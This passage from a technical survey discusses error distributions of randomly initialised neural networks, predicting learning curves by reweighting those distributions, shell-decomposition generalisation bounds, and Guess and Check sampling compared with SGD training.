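At least for untrained networks, some of the spread in a histogram reflects real differences between networks rather than noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares the scores of networks from repeated training runs with a model that treats each network's errors on different test examples as independent. After full training the model fits closely, so most of the variation between runs comes from the finite test set. For networks with little or no training, the scores vary more than the model predicts.

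### What no draw has hit

If k of the K sampled networks land in a bin, that count typically varies by about √k from one sample to another. The cumulative curve gives the share of networks at or below each error. With 95% confidence, the sampled curve is within about 1.36/√K of the true curve at every error. For a million networks, that is 0.14 percentage points, which is precise enough near the peak of the distribution but too coarse to tell whether one network in a million is good or one in a billion.

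A region that no draw hits needs a separate calculation. If the region has probability p, all K draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/K, because e⁻³ is close to 0.05, so 3/K is an upper limit on the region's probability at 95% confidence. For example, if none of a million draws has an error below 10% on this test set, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three networks in a million do, but not that none do.

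If we draw the threshold unit's weights 100 times, there is a 12% chance that none of the draws computes AND. The upper limit on the probability of AND would then be 3%, which is above the true value of 2.1%. Reading the empty bar as a probability of zero would wrongly suggest that the unit can't learn AND.

Scheffer describes the worst case, a class with one perfect rule and an enormous number of rules that are always wrong. A random sample would almost certainly miss the perfect rule. The resulting histogram of errors would be almost exactly right for the class, but using it to predict the learner's error would suggest that the learner will always be wrong, even though a learner that searched the whole class would find the perfect rule.

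In two-class problems with symmetric weights, each draw can count twice, because every network has an equally probable counterpart with all its answers reversed. If none of K draws falls in either tail, the upper limit on each tail's probability is therefore 1.5/K instead of 3/K. Much lower limits require methods that steer the sampling towards rare networks.

### Why random networks cluster near chance

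A network that gives every input the same label has an error of 1/2 when there are two equally common classes, and 9/10 when there are ten. Many untrained networks give nearly every input the same label. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed the cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10 through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With ReLU activations and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, the most common result was that a network labeled nearly all the images as dogs or nearly all as cats. With tanh activations and average pooling, the most common result was an even split.

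An offset in the outputs causes this bias. A two-class network picks the class whose output is larger. ReLU neurons never produce negative numbers, so their average over the inputs is above zero, and the random weights of the next layer turn these averages into a different constant for each class. If the gap between the two constants is twice the typical variation, across inputs, in the difference between the outputs, the network picks the same class about 98% of the time. Francazi and colleagues prove that extra depth amplifies this bias where it exists but doesn't create it. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) describes the strong form similarly, as differences between random initializations outweighing differences between inputs. The bias also occurs with more than two classes. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) report in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network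 Training Dynamics* that large untrained networks tend to favour a small subset of the classes.

A network that gives nearly every input the same label can't do much better or worse than chance when there are two equally common classes. Francazi and colleagues show that if a share G of the inputs gets the same label in this case, accuracy is at most 1 − (G − 1/2). At G = 0.98, the error has to lie between 0.48 and 0.52. Martinetz and Martinetz saw the effect in a network with ten layers of ten neurons. Its histogram of true errors had a tall spike at 0.5, which they attribute to weight settings that give every input the same label.

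Networks that do respond to their inputs can still have errors near chance, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the useful one. For example, if the two classes are round Gaussian clouds with centres four standard deviations apart, on opposite sides of the origin, the formula Theisen and colleagues use gives a linear classifier an error of Φ(−2 cos θ). Here θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line through the centres, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In ten dimensions, about one random classifier in 60 has an error below 10%. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one in 10^100 does, and two thirds of the errors lie between 0.475 and 0.525.

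More networks have error rates far from chance on real images than on random inputs, because real images vary mostly in a few directions. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) studied networks with weights of ±1 and counted errors on a fixed set of labelled examples, rather than true errors. For a single-layer network with random inputs, the distribution of error rates was a bell curve around one half. With handwritten zeros and ones, it fell almost linearly on either side of the peak, so more networks were far from chance.

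A million random draws may contain no network as good as a trained one. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random initialization would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. Their estimate works out to about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. It covers only networks near a single trained one, so the probability of drawing any equally good network could be much larger. Even so, a million draws would be expected to contain none, so their absence is poor evidence that an architecture can't do the task.

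### What the histogram depends on

The histogram depends on the weight distribution, the task and the scoring rule together. Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz (2024), in *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes*, also treat it as depending on both the set of classifiers and the problem. If we keep the same threshold units but replace AND with "copy x₁", the volumes at the five error levels change from 1/48, 17/48, 12/48, 17/48 and 1/48 to 2/48, 7/48, 30/48, 7/48 and 2/48. With "always 1", they become 13/48, 7/48, 8/48, 7/48 and 13/48, so a random unit is 13 times as likely to be perfect as it was with AND.

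Mele and colleagues varied the data in a similar way. When they made one of the two digits more common, the central peak split in two, and the two peaks moved outwards as the imbalance grew. This didn't happen with random inputs, or with synthetic classes whose averages point in opposite directions. The digits probably behave differently because their class averages point in broadly similar directions, so a single-layer network without a bias often puts both classes on the same side. Its error is then the share of the class it gets wrong, just as "always 0" has an error of 1/4 on AND. When the synthetic classes were far apart in opposite directions, most networks were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Mislabelled examples pulled those peaks back towards the centre. If a random share q of the labels is wrong, an error of E on the correct labels becomes q + (1 − 2q)E on average, so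 with 10% wrong labels even a perfect network has an average error of 0.1.

The distribution of true errors depends on the input distribution, even if the correct rule stays the same. Suppose that (1,1) occurs half the time and the other three pairs occur one sixth of the time each. "Always 0" and "always 1" now both have an error of 1/2 on AND. The two peaks merge into one that contains 26/48 of the volume, and the share of units with an error of at most 1/4 falls from 18/48 to 5/48.

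Nobody could have predicted this from the first histogram, because "always 0" and "copy x₁" both had an error of 1/4 in it, while under the new distribution their errors are 1/2 and 1/6. Converting a histogram to another test distribution requires each network's error on each kind of input, and the histogram averages those errors together.

Changing the scoring rule can have the same effect. Averaging the error rates of the two classes, instead of counting all mistakes equally, produces exactly these new figures with the same inputs. A loss that depends on the size of the outputs also depends on the scale of the weights. Peleg and Hein note that scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its training data can reduce the usual training loss to zero without changing any predicted labels.

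Anyone who publishes such a histogram should report at least:

- the architecture and the weight distribution, including the scale of the weights and the treatment of biases
- the labels, the source of the test inputs, the class proportions and the loss
- K and N, and whether all networks shared one test set
- the bin width, and the standard error of a score near the peak and in the lower tail
- the number of networks in the lowest occupied bins, and the upper limit for the empty region below them
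- the share of networks that gave every test input the same label
- the error of the best constant answer and of a trained network on the same test set

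## Predicting learning curves from the error distribution

A learning curve shows how a learner's true error changes as its training set grows. Researchers usually measure it by training networks on sets of different sizes and testing each one. In *Exhaustive Learning* (1990), Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues proposed calculating it from the errors of untrained networks instead.

They studied a simple problem with yes-or-no answers, using networks whose weights could each have only two values. Such a network has finitely many weight settings, so a computer can check them all. For each training set size m, they calculated the average accuracy on new inputs and an entropy, which measures how much variety remains among the networks as examples come in. They concluded that the learning curve depends only on the distribution of accuracies over the networks before learning.

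If this is right, a good histogram of the true errors of random networks is enough to predict the whole learning curve without training a network.

### Reweighting the histogram

A network with true error e gets a random example right with probability 1 − e, so it fits m independent examples with probability (1 − e)^m. A network with 10% error has a 35% chance of fitting ten examples and a 0.003% chance of fitting a hundred.

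Let p(e) be the share of the weight distribution at error e. Averaged over training sets, the share that lies at error e and also fits the m examples is p(e)(1 − e)^m. Dividing by the total over all errors turns these shares into a distribution again:

p_m(e) = p(e)(1 − e)^m / Z(m), where Z(m) = Σ p(e)(1 − e)^m.

Z(m) is the probability that a single random draw succeeds, averaged over training sets. The predicted error after m examples is the mean of e under p_m, and the predicted accuracy is Z(m + 1)/Z(m). In *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992) use a ratio of this kind and estimate it by drawing models at random.

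The predicted error for a given m is a weighted average of the errors of the K sampled networks, where a network with error e has weight (1 − e)^m, its survival factor. The same K networks give the prediction for every m, because only the exponent changes.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the learner chooses at random among the networks that fit the training data, in proportion to their probability under the weight distribution. Guess and Check does this, but gradient descent may not. Bilbro and Van den Bout defend the assumption by arguing that if the result of training depends more on the model and the data than on the details of the algorithm, a distribution that adds no information about the algorithm should predict it reasonably well. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assume that training is noisy and leads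 to a Gibbs distribution, in which a temperature controls how strongly training errors count against a network. At zero temperature, this is the same as choosing at random among the networks that fit.

Less obviously, the formula also assumes that you can average its numerator and denominator separately over training sets and then divide. To get the exact learning curve, you would find the mean error of the networks that fit each training set, then average those means over training sets. Physicists call the formula's shortcut the annealed approximation. Bilbro and Van den Bout write that Tishby, Levin and Solla proposed it for this theory, and that the exact average is inconvenient to evaluate.

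Dividing one average by another counts each training set in proportion to the volume of weights that fits it, so training sets that rule out very little count too much. This doesn't matter if every training set leaves about the same volume. Scheffer proves that the formula becomes exact for an infinitely large class of rules whose training errors are independent. Networks in a real class tend to fail on the same inputs, so their training errors are not independent.

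### The learning curve for AND

We can compare the formula with the exact average for the threshold unit with two inputs. With AND as the correct rule and uniform weights, the volumes at errors 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 were 1, 17, 12, 17 and 1 forty-eighths. After four examples, the survival factors are 1, 0.316, 0.0625, 0.004 and 0. Multiplying each volume by its survival factor leaves 1, 5.38, 0.75, 0.07 and 0 forty-eighths. About three quarters of the surviving volume is therefore at an error of 1/4, and the predicted error is 0.246.

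| Training examples | Uniform weights, formula | Uniform weights, exact | Uniform functions, formula | Uniform functions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.163 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The formula is exact after one example, because any single example leaves half of the volume. After 16 examples with uniform weights, it overestimates the error by a factor of six. Most of the excess comes from training sets that lack the input (1,1). Only 1% of training sets of this size lack it, but they fit both "always 0" and AND, which together have 14 times the volume of AND alone. The formula therefore counts these training sets about 14 times as heavily as those that only AND fits.

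Schwartz and colleagues' conclusion is limited because the formula depends only on the histogram, while the exact curve also depends on which inputs the networks get wrong. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and a third of the weights compute the correct function while the rest compute functions with an error of 1/4. If all the wrong functions fail on the same input, the exact error for large m is about (1/6)(3/4)^m. If half of them fail on one input and half on another, it is about (1/4)(3/4)^m. The histogram is the same in both cases, so the formula gives (1/2)(3/4)^m for both. All three curves fall at the same rate, so in this example the formula gets only the constant in front wrong.

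Uniform weights do worse on AND than uniform functions, whichever way we average, because they put more volume at an error of 1/4 relative to the volume at zero. This ratio is 17 to 1 for uniform weights and 3 to 1 for uniform functions. Most of the 17 comes from the function "always 0", which training has to rule out. Each further example multiplies its expected surviving volume by 3/4, so by the formula it takes about six extra examples to make up the difference between 17 and 3.

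If the correct rule is "always 1", which random weights favour, the advantage reverses. Four examples then reduce the predicted error to 0.052 with uniform weights and 0.179 with uniform functions.

Bilbro and Van den Bout write that the theory must first be tested for sensitivity to the weight distribution. They did this with a network of 20 neurons, each with a position on a line, which training moves towards where the data are dense. They first drew the positions uniformly, then from a distribution skewed away from the data. The level of predicted performance changed somewhat, but the curves flattened out at about the same number of examples, roughly twice the number of neurons. They also trained such networks 5,000 times on sets of 40 points and found the predicted errors qualitatively correct.

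That is encouraging, but moderately good networks are common in that problem. In the AND example, where good networks are rare, the choice of distribution changes the predicted error after 16 examples by a factor of five. The researchers also had no experience with models of more than about 50 adjustable weights.

### The end of the curve depends on the tail

As m grows, the survival factor removes all but the networks with the lowest errors. For small e, (1 − e)^m is close to exp(−me), so a network with an error of 5/m has less than a 1% chance of fitting all m examples. After 1,000 examples, the prediction depends almost entirely on the part of the histogram below an error of 0.005, unless the peak near chance is overwhelmingly larger than that tail.

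The shape of the learning curve depends on the tail of the error distribution. If some of the weight volume has zero error and the next lowest error is g, the predicted error eventually decays exponentially, in proportion to (1 − g)^m, where m is the number of training examples. For the AND function, g = 1/4.

In the second, the errors run continuously down to zero. Suppose that the density is d·e^(d−1) for errors between 0 and 1, where a larger d means fewer good networks. Multiplying by (1 − e)^m gives a beta distribution, whose mean is

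d / (d + m + 1).

Once m is much larger than d, doubling the training set only halves the error. With d = 10, the error is 9% after 100 examples and 1% after 1,000.

For linear classifiers, d is roughly the number of weights. If the inputs have a rotationally symmetric distribution and the classifier has no bias term, the error is proportional to the angle between the classifier's weights and the correct ones. In n dimensions, the share of random directions within a small angle θ of the correct one grows as θ^(n−1), so d = n − 1.

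Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for both kinds of curve in trained networks. They used networks with 50 inputs and no hidden layer on two similar tasks. In the first, every input was 0 or 1, and the correct answer was 1 if more than half of the inputs were 1. In the second, the inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer was 1 if they added up to more than 25. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each training set size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and used 2,048 new examples to estimate each network's error.

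With inputs of 0 or 1 the error fell exponentially, and with continuous inputs it fell roughly as 1/m. The fits were tested by adding realistic noise to the fitted curves and refitting. For inputs of 0 or 1, the exponential curve fitted the real data better than it fitted 40% of the artificial data sets, compared with only 6% for the 1/m curve. For continuous inputs, the figures were 14% for the exponential curve and 40% for the 1/m curve. Harder versions of the two tasks, which needed a hidden layer, gave the same contrast, though the test was inconclusive for the version with inputs of 0 or 1.

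The two kinds of behaviour match the theory, but it is doubtful that a gap explains them. Cohn and Tesauro's preliminary findings suggested that the first task has no gap. A slight change to the weights can make a unit wrong on just one of the 2^50 possible inputs, so the next error level above zero is far too low to detect with any training set. Cohn and Tesauro suggest that there may instead be an "inductive gap", where training for some reason avoids the nearly perfect solutions. In that case, the histogram of random networks would be the wrong starting point.

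### When the sample misses the tail

Because the end of the curve depends on the lowest errors, it depends on the part of the histogram that random sampling estimates worst. Suppose, in a milder version of Scheffer's worst case, that the networks with no error have a volume of one billionth and all the others have an error of 0.5. The formula gives

predicted error = 0.5 × 2^(−m) / (10^(−9) + 2^(−m)),

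leaving out a term too small to matter. As long as 2^(−m) is much larger than one billionth, the error stays near 0.5. The two are equal at m ≈ 30, because 2^30 is about a billion. The error is 0.484 after 25 examples, 0.24 after 30 and 0.014 after 35.

A researcher who draws a million networks from this distribution has a 99.9% chance of drawing none of the good ones. The histogram then has a single bar at 0.5. Every sampled network has the same survival factor, so the reweighted error is 0.5 for every m. At m = 35 examples, this prediction is about 35 times too high, even though the histogram misplaces only one billionth of the probability.

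Collecting more draws helps slowly. Even a billion draws would miss the good networks 37% of the time.

A standard diagnostic for reweighted samples is the effective sample size. If f_i is the survival factor of network i, it is

K_eff = (f₁ + … + f_K)² / (f₁² + … + f_K²).

The effective sample size, K_eff, equals K if all the factors are equal and 1 if a single network has all the weight. The relative standard error of the estimate of Z(m) is at most about 1/√K_eff, or about 10% when K_eff is 100. With 1,000 draws of the threshold unit and AND as the correct rule, K_eff would be about 390 after four examples and 28 after 16. By then, nearly all the weight is on the 21 or so units that compute AND.

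A low effective sample size reliably indicates that the prediction depends on a handful of networks, but the prediction can be bad even when the effective sample size is high. In the example with a billionth of the volume, all the factors are equal, so the effective sample size is the full million at every m and gives no warning.

A sample that misses the tail of the error distribution can have a larger effective size than one that includes it. After 16 examples, a typical sample of 100 threshold units has an effective size of about 3. A sample that missed AND has an effective size of about 36, because the weight is spread over the many units with an error of 1/4. It therefore looks twelve times as reliable, even though its predicted error can never fall below 0.25.

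A better check uses the upper limit of 3/K on the volume that K draws could have missed. We can assign that much volume to zero error, recalculate the learning curve, and compare it with the original. With a million draws that all have an error of 0.5, the recalculated curve predicts an error of 0.477 after 14 examples but 0.005 after 25. The sample therefore supports a prediction of near-chance performance up to about 14 examples, but gives almost no information about performance after 25. Since each example halves the surviving volume, a thousand times as many draws would extend the prediction by only ten examples.

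Noise in the measured errors biases the prediction in the opposite direction, making it too low, because the survival factor favours networks that scored well by chance. If every network has a true error of 0.5 and the test set has N = 10,000 examples, the predicted error falls to about 0.495 at m = 100, although the true error stays at 0.5 however much training data is used. The bias is roughly m/(2N) while it is small, so the test set must be much larger than the training sets being modelled.

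### Counting functions by their error

Some classes of functions are small or regular enough that nobody has to sample them. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) uses the reweighting idea to derive a guarantee for finite classes when the input distribution is known. The guarantee covers every function that fits the training data, so it doesn't assume that the learner chooses among them at random.

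The argument starts from the same survival probability. A function with error e fits m examples with probability (1 − e)^m, and the probability that at least one of several functions fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The traditional bound treats every function with an error of ε or more as if its error were exactly ε, which gives at most |F|(1 − ε)^m for a class of |F| functions. Haussler and colleagues instead sort the functions into error shells, each containing the functions with one particular true error. If Q_j functions have error e_j, then with probability at least 1 − δ no function with an error of ε or more fits the data, provided that

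Σ Q_j (1 − e_j)^m ≤ δ, summed over the shells with e_j ≥ ε.

For AND, the 14 functions of the threshold unit fall into shells of 1, 3, 6, 3 and 1. To be 95% sure that only AND fits using the traditional bound, we need 14 × (3/4)^m to be at most 0.05, which takes 20 examples. With the shell bound, we need 3 × (3/4)^m + 6 × (1/2)^m + 3 × (1/4)^m to be at most 0.05, which takes 15. The exact answer, calculated from how often a training set contains all three inputs needed to single out AND, is also 15.

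For larger classes, they describe learning as a competition. Suppose that a network has N weights, that about exp(N·s(e)) functions have error e, and that there are α examples per weight. The expected number of functions at error e that still fit is

exp(N [s(e) + α ln(1 − e)]).

The first term in the brackets, the entropy, measures how many functions have that error. The second, called the energy, measures how quickly examples eliminate them. When N is large, a shell almost certainly disappears if the sum is negative. The largest error at which the sum is not negative is therefore an upper bound on the error of any network that fits the examples. As α increases, this bound can fall smoothly or drop suddenly when the examples eliminate a whole hump of the entropy curve at once.

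The main example is a single threshold unit with N weights of +1 or −1, no bias, and inputs drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction. The unit's error is proportional to the angle between its weights and the correct ones, so it depends only on how many weights have the wrong sign. As the number of examples grows, the bound on the error falls slowly at first and then drops to zero at 1.448 examples per weight. Calculations from physics, which include a step that hasn't been rigorously justified, put the drop at 1.245 examples per weight for a unit chosen at random from those that fit the data. Computer enumeration of all units with up to 32 weights is consistent with that figure. The traditional bounds would require a number of examples that grows as N^(3/2) to reach zero error.

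With 30 weights, this unit is a realistic example of the missed tail. Only one of its 2^30 (about a billion) settings is correct, and just 466 have fewer than three wrong signs, so a million random draws would more likely than not contain no unit with an error below 0.2. The reweighting formula predicts an error of about 0.005 after 60 examples when applied to all the settings, but it can't go below 0.2 when applied to such a sample. Here the problem does show up in the effective sample size, which would be about 14 out of a million because the errors in the sample are spread out and the few best units get most of the weight.

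Which rule is correct matters as much for these bounds as it did for the threshold unit. Haussler and colleagues consider rules that answer 1 when every input in some chosen subset of N yes-or-no inputs is on. If the correct rule is "always 1", about half of the inputs are off in each example, which eliminates every rule that needs any of them to be on. About log₂N examples, or ten for a thousand inputs, are enough to leave only the correct rule. If the correct rule is "always 0", the bound falls only gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

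### Using the training errors themselves

Q_j counts functions by their true errors, which are known only in artificial problems. In *Estimating the Expected Error of Empirical Minimizers for Model Selection* (1998), Scheffer and Joachims suggested starting from a distribution over error values instead of the usual prior over functions. In *Expected Error Analysis for Model Selection* (1999), they estimated that distribution from the data and used it to choose between classes of rules. The method scores rules from each class on the training examples, uses the histogram of scores to predict the error of the rule with the fewest training mistakes, and picks the class with the lowest predicted error. It runs the learning algorithm only on that class.

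Scheffer compared this with tenfold cross-validation on decision trees with up to six yes-or-no inputs, averaging over 200 randomly chosen correct rules. Tenfold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times for every class.

| Training examples | Histogram of every rule | Histogram of 1,000 random rules | Tenfold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
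| 30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The entries are the true errors of the rules that each method finally chose. With 20 examples, sampling 1,000 rules was nearly as good as scoring every rule, but with 40 it was clearly worse. We would expect this if the sample was missing part of the tail, though the disadvantage had disappeared by 100 examples.

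Lucky scores distort the prediction more when they come from the training examples. Suppose every rule in a huge class guesses by coin flip, so its true error is 0.5. If we treat the rules' scores on ten training examples as true errors and apply the reweighting formula with m = 10, the formula predicts an error of 0.21. This counts the same ten examples twice, once in producing the lucky scores and once in favouring them.

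Scheffer found that this optimism disappears as the training set grows. This holds for a fixed class, because lucky scores become too rare for any of its rules to get one. Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, point out that people normally use larger classes when they have more data. They argue that if the logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to m, the histogram of training errors can remain a smeared version of the histogram of true errors however much data there is. In the coin-flip example, the predicted error would settle at about 0.22 if the class grew fast enough.

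### A bound that allows for the smearing

Langford and McAllester proved that the training histogram can still support a guarantee if the count at each error level is generous enough. Let n(q) be the number of functions whose training error is within a certain margin of q. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, every function with no training mistakes has a true error no higher than the largest q for which

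max(1, 2n(q)) × (1 − q)^m ≥ δ/(4m).

Here q in n(q) is rounded up to a multiple of 1/m, and the margin is 1/m + √(ln(16m²/δ)/(2m − 1)). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.10. The full theorem also covers functions that make some training mistakes, for which a standard bound on unlikely scores replaces (1 − q)^m.

The proof first sorts the functions into m bins by true error and allows each bin an equal part of the permitted failure probability. Within a bin, the chance that any function fits the training data perfectly is at most the number of functions in the bin times the chance that a given one does. This gives a bound much like that of Haussler and colleagues, but it still contains the unknown true number of functions in each bin. To replace these counts, the proof uses an earlier lemma of McAllester's, which implies that, with high probability, at least half of the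 functions in every bin have training errors within the margin of their true errors. Twice the number of functions inside the margin is therefore at least the true count.

In their introductory example, one function has no training errors and all the others in the class are wrong on half of the training set. With 2^100 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the traditional bound puts the first function's true error at 7.0% or less, and the shell bound puts it at 1.2% or less. The shell bound is lower because the functions with training errors near 50% can't plausibly have low true errors, and there is almost no chance that any of 2^100 functions with a true error of 50% would get all 1,000 examples right.

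They also prove that, for large training sets, no bound based only on a function's training error and the distribution of true errors can be tighter than the version with the true counts. A tighter bound would have to use other information, such as which functions fail on the same inputs. A neural network with 32-bit weights is a finite class, so the theorem applies to it in principle, but nobody can count the training errors of all its weight settings.

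For some classes, a computer can compute the full histogram without evaluating every function. A decision tree with a fixed shape divides the inputs into groups and labels each group, and Langford and McAllester note that the histogram over all possible labellings takes only a modest calculation. For other classes, they suggest estimating the counts by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the class in small random steps. They offer this as a practical possibility, and their theorem does not cover the sampling error.

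Independent random draws would tighten the bound very little. If none of a million sampled functions has a low training error, the class could still contain up to 3|F|/1,000,000 such functions at 95% confidence. In the example with 2^100 functions, using that upper limit in place of the full count only lowers the bound from 7.0% to about 6.6%. Lowering it to 1.2% requires evidence that low training errors are about 10^24 times rarer than one in a million.

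## Keeping only the random networks that fit the training data

The learning-curve formula used true errors to estimate what share of random networks would fit m examples. With an actual training set, a researcher can use Guess and Check to find the networks that fit it.

### How Guess and Check works

Buzaglo and colleagues write the procedure as an algorithm with two inputs, the weight distribution and the training set. One way to run it is this:

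1. Draw every weight from the weight distribution, without using the training data.
2. Run the network on the training examples one at a time. At the first mistake, discard the network and return to step 1.
3. Keep the first network that gets every training example right.
4. Start again from step 1 for each further network, then test all the kept networks on held-out examples.

A failed draw does not affect the next one. A researcher could speed up the search by adjusting a few weights of a network that nearly fits, but then the result would depend on the path the search took.

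Because the draws are independent, the accepted networks are exact draws from the weight distribution given zero training error. Let p be the probability that a random network fits the training set, and let f be a function that fits it and has prior probability P(f). The probability that the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t computes f is (1 − p)^(t−1) P(f). Summing over t gives P(f)/p, the probability that a random network computes f given that it fits. The same argument works for any region of weight space in place of f. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this is rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Because the samples are exact, there is no need to check for convergence.

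Suppose the correct rule for the threshold unit with uniform weights is AND, and the training set holds two examples, (0,0) with label 0 and (1,1) with label 1. Four functions fit these examples. AND takes up 1/48 of the weight volume, and OR, "copy x₁" and "copy x₂" take up 2/48 each. A random unit therefore fits with probability 7/48, and Guess and Check needs about seven draws on average. An accepted unit computes AND with probability 1/7 and each of the other three functions with probability 2/7. Its mean true error is 2/7, compared with 1/2 for all random units.

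### What it costs

If a random network fits the training data with probability p, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. When p is small, about one in 20 searches takes more than three times the average. If a researcher accepts N networks after M draws, N/M is an estimate of p with a relative error of about 1/√N. Peleg and Hein report this estimate alongside their test accuracies.

As a baseline, suppose each draw labelled the training examples uniformly at random. It would fit a training set of 32 binary labels with probability 2^−32, about 2 in 10 billion. A computer testing a million networks a second would take about 72 minutes on average to find one that fits. With 64 labels, the average wait would be about 585,000 years. With ten classes instead of two, a random labelling fits 30 examples with probability 10^−30, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10^16 years on average.

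A random network can be more or less likely to fit the training data than a uniformly random labelling, because the prior over functions isn't uniform. If the threshold unit's training set contains all four input pairs, a random labelling fits with probability 1/16, or 6.3%. A random unit fits with probability 27.1% if the target function is "always 1", but only 2.1% if it is AND, and it never fits if the target is "exactly one input is on".

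The gain can be enormous for larger networks. In the seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, the hundredth most common function appears in about 0.011% of draws. If that function were the correct rule, Guess and Check would need about 9,000 draws to fit all 128 possible inputs, whereas guessing the labels at random would take 2^128. In general, the expected number of draws cannot exceed one over the prior probability of the correct function, however many examples the training set holds. This limit is too high to be useful when random weights almost never compute the correct function.

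Peleg and Hein note that on very small training sets the prior often lowers the chance of fitting the data, because so many random networks give nearly every input the same label. Suppose a training set has one image from each of two classes, and 90% of random networks give both images the same label. Only the remaining 10% can fit the set, and by symmetry half of those swap the two labels. A random network therefore fits with probability 5%, compared with 25% for a random labelling.

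As in the learning-curve formula, each new example multiplies the probability that a random network fits all the training data, on average, by the true accuracy of the networks that fit the earlier examples. If those networks are no better than chance on two balanced classes, each new example doubles the expected number of samples needed to find a network that fits. If they are 83% accurate and all new examples are equally hard, each one multiplies that number by only 1.2. Going from 16 to 32 examples then makes the search about 20 times as long, compared with 65,536 times for a random labelling. Guess and Check is therefore practical with larger training sets on tasks where the accepted networks generalise well, and its results at the largest sizes may be biased towards such tasks.

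### The case for random networks

Chiang and colleagues used Guess and Check to test whether generalisation depends on the optimiser. *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides on the paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes the main experiment. They repeatedly drew the weights of a LeNet, an early convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted the training set. The tasks were to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs or two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training sets had between 2 and 32 examples, and the network had more than 10,000 weights. That many weights is enough for bad solutions to exist, and they report that the network can fit the training set perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test examples.

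On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random networks that fit the training data had test accuracy very similar to that of SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. On MNIST, they were also much more accurate than linear models. Test accuracy kept improving as training loss fell, even though every network in the comparison already had 100% training accuracy.

Networks with zero training error can still differ in training loss, because the loss depends on how far the correct class's output exceeds the other, while the predicted label depends only on which output is larger. A researcher can therefore filter these networks further by setting a loss threshold. Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks found by SGD and by Guess and Check into bins by loss, then compared accuracies within each bin. They concede that without the bins SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the networks that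 Guess and Check finds have relatively high losses.

The volume hypothesis is about typical networks with zero training error, and the typical ones were in the high-loss bins, so comparing networks only within a low-loss bin is a large concession. A match there shows that random sampling can produce networks as good as SGD's, but not that such networks fill most of the volume.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods: Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search, which tries random changes to the best network found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Each method builds on earlier successful changes, so the final network isn't a random draw from the weights that fit the training data.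 The results do suggest the weaker claim that a network trained without gradients can generalise.

### The effect of SGD's starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and concluded that Chiang and colleagues had made SGD look worse than it is by drawing its starting weights from too wide a range. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for a LeNet and produce large outputs. If the correct class's output exceeds the other class's by g, the usual logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), and its slope is 1/(1 + e^g) in size. The slope is about 0.48 at g = 0.1 but about two billionths at g = 20. Once a network with large outputs gets its training examples right, its gradients are so small that training effectively stops.

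In the main test, the training set had eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. For each procedure and weight distribution, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images and tested them on 2,008 images. SGD made 60 passes through the training data at a fixed step size, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

| How the networks were obtained | Mean test accuracy |
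|---|---|
| Guess and Check, weights uniform on [−1, 1] | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform on [−1, 1] | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |
| SGD, starting from networks accepted by Guess and Check | 95% |

With the original starting weights, the two procedures performed almost equally well. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights to its size, SGD made less than a quarter as many test errors as the random networks. The accuracy of Guess and Check barely changed between weight distributions. This is expected because the labels a ReLU network without biases predicts don't depend on the scale of its weights. Peleg and Hein's full-size LeNet does have 228 biases among its 43,746 parameters, but these evidently made little difference.

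The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which Peleg and Hein used Guess and Check with the properly scaled distribution to find 500 networks. These had a mean test accuracy of 82.5%. They then ran SGD from each one, and almost all of the networks improved, although they already made no mistakes on the training data. This is the most direct evidence that SGD does more than pick a random network that fits the training data, since every run started from such a network. The networks ended up no better than those trained from an ordinary random start.

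The near-tie in the first two rows is hard to reconcile with Chiang and colleagues' remark that SGD would do much better without the bins, because Peleg and Hein used no bins for these averages. The two groups may have run SGD for different lengths of time or with different step sizes, and either difference could matter when the gradients are this small.

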